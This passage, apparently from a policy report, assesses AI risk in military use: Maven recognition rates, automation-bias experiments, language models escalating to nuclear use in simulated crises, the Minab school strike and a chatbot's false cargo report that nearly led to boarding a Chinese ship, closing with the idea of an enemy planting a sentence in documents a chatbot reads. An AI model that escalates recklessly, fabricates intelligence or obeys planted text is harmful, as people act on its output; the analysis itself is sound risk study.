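Supporters of fast adoption can reply that reviewers working from documents miss faults that soldiers find in a day. Hegseth wants operators to try AI tools and report back "within days not years", so that developers can update them faster than the enemy can adapt. Distribution shift strengthens this reply, because developers test only for the conditions they have thought of. Plummer, who wants the military to slow down, describes a test in which marines hid inside a cardboard box and approached an autonomous weapon, whose sensors never detected them. Plummer also wants more field experiments, but wants them done before the military buys a system.

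Faults come to light sooner when people use a system often and can see its mistakes. If a fault appears once in 500 uses, it takes about 1,500 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An office assistant that answers a million questions a day would show the fault about 2,000 times a day. A gun that fires 50 times a year in exercises would take 30 years to reach 1,500 uses. If the army replaced the model whenever a new one came out, much of the earlier evidence would no longer apply.

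Exercises are also an imperfect substitute for war. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) points out that AI needs many opportunities for training, but war is rare and unpredictable, so AI's success in commerce may be a poor guide to its performance in combat. Even in combat, a crew that destroys the wrong vehicle from 20 kilometres away may never learn of its mistake.

An army could get some of the benefit of early use without the danger by running a new model beside the old system for a month, with nobody acting on its outputs. This would meet Hegseth's 30-day deadline if he counted the trial as deployment.

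Someone also has to record the faults and pay for repairs. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, an earlier audit of how agencies buy AI, found that the department's policy did not require staff to collect lessons from their purchases. The identification equipment that failed to protect friendly aircraft in 2003 had performed badly in repeated exercises, so users had found the fault years earlier.

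## Whether AI errs differently from the people it assists

When soldiers report that a new recognition system mistakes tractors for missile launchers, the fault may not be an AI-specific risk, because the analysts who did the job before may have made the same mistake just as often. Researchers have to observe people doing the task to find out whether the danger would disappear or change in kind if a person did it, and few published studies include such observations.

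A fair comparison gives people and software the same cases, time and information. If the software gets clear summer images while the analysts get whatever arrived in January, the weather may explain the difference in their scores. If analysts have eight seconds per image in the test but two minutes in their real job, the test makes them look worse than they are. Information is harder to equalise. An analyst may know from the radio that a friendly convoy is due, while the software has only the picture. A ministry probably needs results without the radio log, which show whether the analyst or the software is better at recognising vehicles, and results with it, which show what the army would lose by replacing the analyst.

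A person and a machine can have the same error rate but make mistakes in different conditions, which need different remedies. Each might miss 10 tanks in 100, the person at the end of a night shift and the machine whenever it snows. If they both miss the same ten tanks, neither can catch the other's mistakes.

### Recognition rates

The figures for Maven given earlier, 60% for the system and 84% for human analysts, come from a Bloomberg article. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* summarised that article on 29 February 2024, so the test is nearly three years old, if not older. Military Times presents the figures as accuracy in identifying objects generally, but the Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* reports that the task was to identify a tank and that Maven's score fell to 30% in snow.

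Neither article gives the soldiers' score in snow, which was presumably also below 84%, or the time they had. Neither gives how often the soldiers or Maven reported a tank where there was none. Such false alarms can easily matter more than misses. If 100 of 10,000 vehicles are tanks and a recogniser wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will raise 495 false alarms, however many real tanks it finds.

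Accuracy also depends heavily on the task. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that, a week into its combat trials, Maven's first algorithm was about 80% accurate at picking out people, vehicles and types of building in drone video. Telling a tank from a lorry is harder than telling a vehicle from a house, so the later figure of 60% does not mean that the software got worse. Camouflage also makes the task harder. In 2026 the director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of its targets because of camouflage, but gave no figure for human operators.

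Accuracy per object does not account for speed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, could match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff during the invasion of Iraq. If an analyst labelled 100 objects an hour at 84% accuracy and software labelled 1,000 at 60% (the speeds are invented), the software would get 600 right to the analyst's 84, but it would also get 400 wrong to the analyst's 16. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the 400 errors are caught before anyone fires.

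People who are unsure can ask for a second look, and software may be worse at flagging when it needs one. In 2021, a US Air Force general said that an experimental targeting tool had been right about 25% of the time in real conditions while rating its confidence at 90%, according to Military Times. The general blamed the training data. People can be badly overconfident too, and without giving soldiers the same test, we can't tell whether they would have judged their own accuracy better.

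### What people get wrong in combat

Combat records also show how people err. A common claim is that misidentification, in which troops mistake civilians for enemies, caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. The figure appears in a report by CNA (2018), a US research organisation, but the underlying analysis seems to be older. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a US Joint Staff paper written by a CNA analyst, cites the Joint Civilian Casualty Study of August 2010 in calling misidentification the "primary cause" of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. The 2013 paper gives no percentage.

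Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, restates the claim as half of all *incidents* of civilian harm, and links it to a study of more than 2,000 of them. A share of incidents can be very different from a share of deaths. If troops at each of ten checkpoints kill a civilian they mistook for a fighter, and an airstrike on real fighters kills 30 bystanders, misidentification accounts for 91% of the incidents but 25% of the deaths. Reliable counts also began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war. It is therefore safer to call misidentification the main cause than to give its share as half.

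Many of these errors were about people's intentions. Troops shot a driver who did not respond to warnings at a checkpoint, and an airstrike hit people who were digging beside a road that military vehicles used. An image recogniser could have correctly labelled the diggers as people with shovels, but the mistake about their purpose would have remained. High accuracy at recognising tanks is therefore poor evidence that AI would have prevented such deaths. AI might have helped where troops mistook a long-handled tool for a weapon, a problem the Joint Staff paper suggests addressing with better optics. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) argue in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* that the debate about AI in war has paid too little attention to protective uses of this kind.

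The human error rate can also fall. From mid-2009, new guidance and training reduced the civilian casualties that international forces caused in Afghanistan, without apparent harm to their missions or their own safety. A tool that makes fewer errors than soldiers did in 2008 might not improve on their performance in 2012, and training might be cheaper than the tool.

### Wrong advice from AI and from people

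An AI tool that only gives advice does harm when someone believes a wrong answer. People also believe human advisers who are wrong, so an experiment on automation bias needs to include both AI and human advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports such an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

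In most rounds, participants then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The experimenters attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described that adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The task and time limits were the same whichever adviser was named, so the design isolates the effect of believing that advice comes from AI.

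Experience with AI did not steadily reduce overreliance. The pattern resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge tend to be the most overconfident.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

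| Result | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice from AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed their answer after advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to a wrong answer from AI, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
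| Switched to a wrong answer from AI, as a share of easy rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted for background) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two rows matter most here. The difference between AI and human advice was not statistically significant in either group. The cadets' experiment had only about 1,000 rounds of each kind, so it could have missed a gap of a couple of percentage points, and the differences between treatments were significant in the full sample of 9,000. Still, most of what looks like automation bias in this task seems to be a general willingness to take advice, which supports classing it as AI-amplified at most. A more direct test would be how often people followed wrong advice from the human analyst, but Kahn and colleagues do not report this.

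Unlike the matched public, cadets paid attention to whether the adviser was well tested. That is encouraging for armies that tell their operators how a tool performed in trials. But the cadets' lower error rate is hard to attribute to West Point's training. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets' error rate was still lower after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. However, the cadets were volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited, and the adjustment cannot rule out that the academy selects careful people.

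Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of easy rounds. This probably overstates distrust. They count advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, and the number of rounds suggests that they included cases where the participant's first answer already matched the advice, leaving nothing to switch.

A reliable tool may mislead its users more than the aircraft experiment suggests, because the advice in that experiment was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator whose tool has been right for six months will probably check it less. People might also check a human analyst less if the analyst were always right, but the experiment did not test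 this.

### Language models in simulated crises

Early work on language models in crises had no human players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues let models run invented nations. Each simulation covered 14 days and gave the models 27 actions to choose from, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Most models escalated, some began arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

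For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts and put them in 48 teams to play US officials in a confrontation with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to plan what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o received the same briefing and the same 21 possible actions, and each model simulated whole teams' discussions.

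GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9, so the more capable models did not behave more like people. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon do the targeting. After a calm first move, 65% of human teams turned aggressive in the second, compared with 73% to 86% for the models. This difference is uncertain because the human figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%.

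The simulated discussions differed more clearly from the human ones. Simulated team members rarely disagreed, even when told to, and describing them all as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the team's choices. This is a serious fault in software meant to stand in for people in an exercise, but it is less relevant to software that gives advice, because the models in this study had to imitate human teams and were not asked what they would recommend. The game was also designed to have no best answer, so the study could show that models and experts differ but not which of them was wrong.

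In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other as leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. GPT-5.2 did so in 64% of its games, Gemini in 79% and Claude in 86%. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but a model deliberately chose it in only one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, which the simulation's random accidents escalated to all-out war.

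GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. An army that tested it only without deadlines would have greatly underestimated how often it used them under time pressure.

Payne's games had no human players, so Payne compares the models with history, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. But the rules probably encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a big enough gain won the game. A person playing to win might also have used nuclear weapons, since the cities were imaginary.

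*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) used a much larger sample. It put 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, to eight models in different versions, which produced about 380,000 answers. Models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of the escalation answers, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias because the two countries have different nuclear doctrines.

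A rate under 2% is less at odds with Payne's 95% than it appears, because each game offers many chances to use a weapon. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions across both players. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rules and deadlines may account for much of the remaining gap.

Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison either. They explain that experts disagree so much that a baseline would need a wide range of them. Among these studies, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues can support the claim that language models escalate more than people do. That study used models from 2023 and 2024 in a game without right answers. Listing escalation as an AI-specific risk in a defence strategy would go well beyond this evidence.

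### When errors coincide

A tool that is worse than the people using it can still help them if it makes different mistakes. At the 2024 rates, soldiers would miss 16 tanks in 100 and Maven would miss 40. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same tank about 6 times. The overlap could be as high as 16, in which case Maven would find nothing the soldiers had missed, or as low as zero, in which case the two together would find all 100. The crew would still have to decide which to believe when the soldiers and Maven disagreed. Testing both on the same images would be enough to measure the overlap, but the published figures don't include that number.

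Copies of the same model are more likely to fail together, as with the hundred drones in the earlier example, but a language model does not always give the same answer to the same question. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in a random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two headquarters that ask the same model the same question could therefore get very different advice.

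The answers are still far from independent, since five random picks from five options would all match only about once in 600 tries. Asking the model again is therefore a weak check on its first answer. Engineers can make a model more consistent by reducing the randomness in how it chooses words, but if its most likely answer is wrong, it will give that wrong answer more often. Officers would also disagree with one another, and perhaps with their own answers a month later, so without a human baseline nobody knows whether 43% is low.

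Using models from different companies may help, depending on the subject. Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight models, 27 gave significantly different patterns of answers on escalation, but none did on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, where nearly every answer was no. These patterns record only how often each model chose each option, so they do not show whether two models go wrong on the same questions. An army would want to know that before using one model to check the other.

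Human review can also fail when the tool does, because the reviewer may be persuaded by the mistake. If a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 sightings, the adjusted rates in the aircraft experiment imply that cadets would switch to the wrong answer about 8 times and the matched public about 18. People and models can also independently overlook the same thing. In the Taiwan game, describing the AI weapon as highly accurate in some briefings but not others had no detectable effect on the recommendations of the human teams or any of the three models.

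A ministry should test reviewers on output that contains the AI tool's mistakes, because their error rate when working alone could make the reviewer and tool together look much safer than they are.

### What a simulated crisis leaves out

Even the study with a human comparison measures how people play a wargame rather than how they would act in a real crisis, because its 214 experts knew that their mistakes would have no real consequences. Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that models may lack an equivalent, but people playing a wargame may also lack much of that fear.

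Fixed options also leave out much of what leaders do in a crisis, such as consulting allies, sending a private message or waiting for better information. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of questions with "none of the above" as an option, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Many of the alternatives the models proposed combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. A benchmark that forces a choice between a threat and doing nothing may therefore exaggerate how often a model would recommend the threat.

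A model is more likely to summarise reports or draft options for staff than to decide whether to go to war. Its most dangerous error might be to leave out the one report that contradicts the others, and none of these simulations measured that. A ministry could test for it by running the same crisis exercise with several groups of officers, some with the model and some without, and planting a report that should change their decision. It would need many groups of each kind, because officers disagree even when given identical reports.

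## Whether a military failure can be traced to AI

Investigators can't rerun a real military failure with other officers, as trainers can with an exercise, so they have to estimate how much of it AI caused. One way is to list the events that led to the failure and ask whether each would have happened if nobody had used AI. The answers are partly guesswork, but it helps to compare the failure with a similar one that didn't involve AI, because any event that appears in both can happen without AI.

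Two incidents in 2026 have close precedents from the 1990s. American missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, much as American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. US forces also nearly boarded a Chinese ship because a chatbot misidentified its cargo. In 1993, they pursued another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, over chemicals that were not on board.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), an elite branch of Iran's armed forces. Its site had once been part of the base. The wall between them was built between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian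 School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that a commercial image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website.

The American targeting database still listed the site as military. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, describes how an intelligence analyst noticed changes there in 2019 and wrote a remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database. Other staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but none corrected the entry.

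The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to enter changes by hand. GAO criticised its "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020, and its replacement is years late. Many entries were old. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and when relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the agencies needed more than a year to update several thousand targets there.

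In late February 2026, negotiations with Iran collapsed and the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming opening assault. Planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. They used Maven to combine intelligence and rank the targets. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the entry for the Minab site, and confidence that it was military stayed high throughout. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had cut its civilian harm reduction team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team looked at the site.

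The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the strike came at about 10:45 a.m. on 28 February, roughly an hour after the bombing began. Counts of the dead differ. The Inquirer's early figure was at least 175, while Military Times gave at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. In June the Los Angeles Times put the total at nearly 200, including an estimated 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission later reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). None of the explanations of the strike depends on which count is correct.

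### Rival explanations

In March, former officials told Semafor, a US news site, that the fault lay with the thousands of staff who build target lists long before a war (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). The base was probably a "deliberate" target from such a list, whereas the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

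Bloomberg's later account, which draws on more than two dozen current and former officials, gives AI a larger role. Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI contributed to the school strike, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target.

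Palantir, which makes Maven, answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

These accounts could all be right, since Maven can work as designed and still pass on a stale entry. The former officials explain how a false entry stayed in the database, Bloomberg's sources explain why nobody caught it in time, and Palantir denies that its software malfunctioned. The accounts disagree mainly about who was responsible for catching the error. Palantir says it was not, some staff thought the software was checking for such errors, and the team that might have caught it had one member left.

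The sources' own interests could also bias what they say. Palantir has a $1.3 billion contract to protect, and some of the anonymous officials may have taken part in the decisions they describe. Bloomberg's account of how Maven was used probably deserves more weight than Semafor's, because it came months later and drew on people involved in the inquiry.

Retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a human made the final decision. Pentagon policy requires this, but human approval does not show how much AI contributed, because whoever approved the target relied on what Maven and the reviewers had presented.

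Publishing the inquiry's findings could resolve much of this. The investigators submitted them in April, but they remained unpublished in late October, when Hegseth's advisers planned to hold them until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The House and Senate have each drafted provisions to force their release. The Pentagon also delayed a separate intelligence review tied to the strike, according to a CNN story summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Without these documents, outsiders cannot tell which image of the site Maven displayed, how high it ranked the target, or how long any reviewer spent on it.

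### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring at least 20 people. The bombs landed where the planners had aimed them, but the planners had mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency about 300 metres away.

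George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the mistake to a House of Representatives committee that July. A CIA officer had the arms agency's street address but no map that marked its building, and so estimated its position from house numbers on parallel streets. This was a rough method for land navigation and was not designed for aiming bombs.

Reviewers then checked the target against databases that should have shown any embassy at the site. The embassy had moved in 1996, and none of the databases had its new location, although American diplomats had visited it there. Another intelligence officer doubted that the building belonged to the arms agency and telephoned colleagues to say so, but the strike went ahead. Tenet acknowledged that database maintenance had suffered because staff had too much work. This account needs the same caution as Palantir's, because it comes from the agency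 that made the mistake and China rejected it.

### Minab with the AI removed

The table sets the links at Minab beside the nearest thing in Belgrade and asks what would be left without AI.

| Link at Minab | Nearest counterpart in Belgrade | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| The database kept an old description of the site | Databases lacked the embassy's new location | Remains |
| An analyst's remark never reached commanders | An officer's telephoned doubts did not stop the strike | Remains |
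| Each reviewer trusted the same wrong entry | Reviewers trusted the same faulty databases | Remains |
| Centcom cut its civilian-harm team to one person | Too few people maintained the databases | Remains |
| Staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence | Staff expected databases to flag embassies | Remains in another form, probably weaker |
| Planners prepared more than 1,000 targets in days | The CIA prepared a single target | Shrinks, unless planners find many more staff |

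Most of the steps that led to the failure at Minab are older than AI. A planner who recorded it as "AI misidentifies a school" would send testers to examine an image recogniser and leave the database unchanged.

AI made the most difference to the pace of planning, but how much depends on what "without AI" means. If the United States had hired enough people to prepare the same 1,000 targets by hand, the stale entry would still have been among them, and the missiles would probably still have hit the school. If planners had instead kept their existing staff and worked at the speed of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they would have prepared fewer than half as many targets for the first day. They might then have left the base until later, when parents would probably have been keeping their children at home. So AI may have affected how many children died even if it had no influence on the choice of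 building. But planners might have put a naval base near the top of any list, in which case slower planning would not have delayed the strike.

Defense One (2026) goes further and takes the strike as a sign that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. Arithmetic gives this some support. One review team working round the clock for three days would have had just over four minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Ten teams sharing the work would have had 43 minutes per target.

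However, time pressure cannot explain why the entry stayed unchanged in the years before the war. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019 with no campaign under way. Those reviews may have been cursory, since nobody was about to fire at the building, but they still suggest that extra time does little for reviewers who have no reason to doubt the database.

Knowing whether commanders ordered target vetting would help to settle how much the pace mattered. In this additional check, which is optional under American doctrine, officials review new images and any disagreements about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip it before the opening day of a campaign, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that it is unclear whether Centcom used it. If commanders skipped it because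 they had 1,000 targets to approve, the pace that AI allowed was an important cause. If they carried it out and still failed to identify the school, the strike looks much more like the one in Belgrade.

Newer images might not have been enough either. NDTV, citing the New York Times, reports that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But the school's walls and football pitch were already visible in 2018, so images from 2019 should have shown them. The officials' images may have been older than that or less sharp, or they may have shown these features and nobody recognised a school.

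The expectation that Maven would flag stale intelligence resembles automation bias. However, people in the aircraft experiments accepted wrong advice, while some staff in the Minab case seem to have taken the lack of a warning as evidence that the software had checked. The reviewers in 1999 relied on their databases in the same way. AI probably makes this mistake easier to make, because people may assume that software able to process thousands of documents in seconds would also notice when two of them contradict each other. None of the experiments described here measured whether it does.

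The staff cuts are easier to classify. ProPublica describes how the Pentagon dismantled its civilian-protection staff before the war. A ministry can cut such a team whether or not it uses AI, so this is a non-AI risk. The risk would be AI-amplified if officials made the cuts because they expected software to take over the work, but nothing published so far indicates that they did.

Removing the AI also leaves out the possibility, raised by Albergotti, that more AI would have saved the school. Software could have compared the target list with public maps and flagged the site for a person to examine. Since the strike, Palantir has built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets. Centcom has also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). If such a tool flagged 5% of 1,000 targets, reviewers could re-examine those 50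 in a few days. But someone would still have to correct the database. The analyst had already flagged the site in 2019, and a machine's warning would have been just as useless if it too had been recorded in an unconnected tool.

The published accounts of Minab describe no step in the failure that only AI could have caused. If there was one, it may have been in the text that accompanied the target. Military Times reports that Claude drafted legal justifications for strikes as well as helping to rank targets. A justification that only repeated the database entry would have added little to the mistake already there. But if the model invented supporting details, such as recent military activity at the site, that would be an AI-specific failure, and it might help to explain why the reviewers were so confident. The inquiry may show whether this happened.

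### The Chinese ship, 2026

The evidence about the ship is much weaker. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Later articles mostly repeat that report, so their number does not help confirm it. CNN's sources were anonymous, and neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific answered its request for comment.

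In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at a special operations command was reviewing intelligence on the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The analyst queried a chatbot, which combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals). Its answer was that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

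Officials treated the report as regular intelligence. Four sources told CNN that the military moved towards intercepting the ship, and two said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

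CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Which kind it was may matter little, since a former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* described the government's internal tools as mostly copies of commercial ones. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that there is also no public information about what checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

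### The Yinhe affair, 1993

In July 1993 American officials told China that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship on its way to the Gulf, was carrying two chemicals that Iran could use to make chemical weapons. China denied it. American warships and aircraft followed the ship, and ports in the region refused to let it dock while the United States objected, so it waited at sea for about three weeks.

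The Chinese ship docked at Dammam in Saudi Arabia, where Saudi inspectors searched it with American advisers present. The inspectors finished on 4 September and found neither chemical on board. American officials said they had acted in good faith on several sources, all of which had turned out to be wrong, and they refused to apologise. The analysts had therefore made much the same mistake without using a chatbot, and their government had acted on it for six weeks.

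### What the chatbot added

The early and late steps in the 2026 case could happen without AI. Intelligence about cargo is often incomplete, and commanders act on reports that look official, especially reports about nuclear weapons. The steps in between depend much more on the chatbot.

One of them is the false answer about the cargo. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* and TechRadar call it a hallucination, the usual word for a fabricated answer, but other retellings mention only a wrong identification. How to class the risk depends on which description is right. If the manifest listed vacuum pumps, which are useful in both food factories and uranium enrichment, an analyst in a hurry could also have assumed the worst, so the error would be AI-amplified. If the chatbot named centrifuge parts that appeared in none of its sources, the failure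 would be AI-specific. Investigators could probably tell which it was by comparing the answer with the documents the chatbot drew on.

AI can also contribute to a failure by formatting the report. People put false claims into the correct format long before AI, but an analyst who writes up a finding by hand has to go back to the sources for names, dates and quantities, and may notice that a source does not support the conclusion. When AI writes up the finding, the analyst loses that chance to catch the mistake. Readers also lose a warning sign, because a hurried report no longer looks hurried.

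The report might also never have been written without the chatbot. Combining a manifest with intercepted communications can take an analyst hours, and a busy one might not have looked into this ship any further. AI lets analysts follow up weak suspicions quickly. They will sometimes uncover a real shipment and sometimes raise a false alarm. As with the hypothetical intelligence unit, the number of reports matters as well as the share that are wrong.

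The way officials caught the error may be slightly encouraging. In 1993 the sources themselves were wrong, so rereading them could not reveal the mistake, and only a search of the ship settled the matter. In 2026 the error seems to have arisen between the sources and the chatbot's answer, and officials found it without opening a container. Errors of this kind may be fairly easy to catch if somebody compares the answer with its sources before the aircraft take off. But officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking information from AI tools, and in this case nobody seems to have made the comparison until the last moment.

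The United States also came much closer to using force in 2026 than in 1993. In 1993 American officials raised their suspicion with China and waited for an agreed inspection, whereas in 2026 boarding teams were getting ready before anyone had properly checked the report. A source told CNN that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". That may be true here, but the United States was at war with Iran in 2026 and not in 1993, and war alone could explain much of the haste.

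AI therefore seems to have played a larger part in the near-boarding than in the strike on the school at Minab. The report in the near-boarding case would probably not have existed without the chatbot, whereas the false entry in the Minab case was in the database years before the war. The near-boarding is the stronger reason to list AI separately in a risk register, even though nobody died and the evidence comes from one news story.

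### Why one case gives no rate

Tenet told Congress that the embassy strike was the only one of the 1999 campaign that the CIA had organised. The agency's one target was wrong, which is an error rate of 100%, but a single case does not show that its next target was certain to be wrong.

Minab gives only a very imprecise estimate of the targeting error rate. Planners hit about 1,000 targets on the first day and one of them was a school, which suggests a rate of 0.1%. But if each target had the same independent chance of being wrong, one error in 1,000 would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with any true rate from about 0.003% to 0.56%.

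Even this requires a check of the other targets, and no such check is public. The Iranian Red Crescent had counted more than 1,300 civilian deaths by 11 March, according to The Intercept (2026), but that figure may include bystanders killed near correctly identified targets. Airwars, a British group that monitors airstrikes, found that far more sites were hit in the first days of the war than in any recent American or Israeli campaign. It cautioned that the number of targets alone cannot predict the rate of civilian harm.

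For the ship, even the number of opportunities for error is unknown. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people used the Pentagon's generative AI platform in its first five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. One serious error in 30 million prompts would be an extremely low rate. However, most of those prompts probably had nothing to do with intelligence, and the analyst may have used a different chatbot. If only 2,000 answers had gone into intelligence reports, the rate would be one in 2,000. The number of errors is also uncertain, because The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before.

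The errors that become public are also unrepresentative. If a chatbot wrongly reports nuclear parts on a ship, the military sends aircraft and boarding teams, and many people hear about it. If it missed real nuclear parts, the ship would sail on and probably nobody would know. Counting known incidents therefore exaggerates the share of false alarms among all mistakes. The older cases have the same problem. People remember Belgrade and the *Yinhe* because they caused international crises, while routine human errors from the 1990s left far less trace. Two famous failures with AI and two without it cannot show whether working with or without AI is safer.

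To estimate an error rate, a ministry has to choose cases before it knows how they turned out. It could draw 300 AI-assisted reports at random and compare every claim with the sources. If it found no serious errors, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. It would also need to check reports written without AI in the same way. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 0.5% with reasonable reliability would take about 4,700 reports of each kind. For target lists, the ministry could compare a random sample of entries with recent images in peacetime, when there is still time to correct the database.

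## Whether attacks on AI are ordinary cyber attacks

As far as anyone knows, no enemy was involved in the false report about the Chinese ship. But an enemy who could plant a sentence in one of the documents the chatbot read might have produced the same report on purpose. Armed forces already employ people to defend their computers, but specialists disagree about whether the methods those people use also protect AI.

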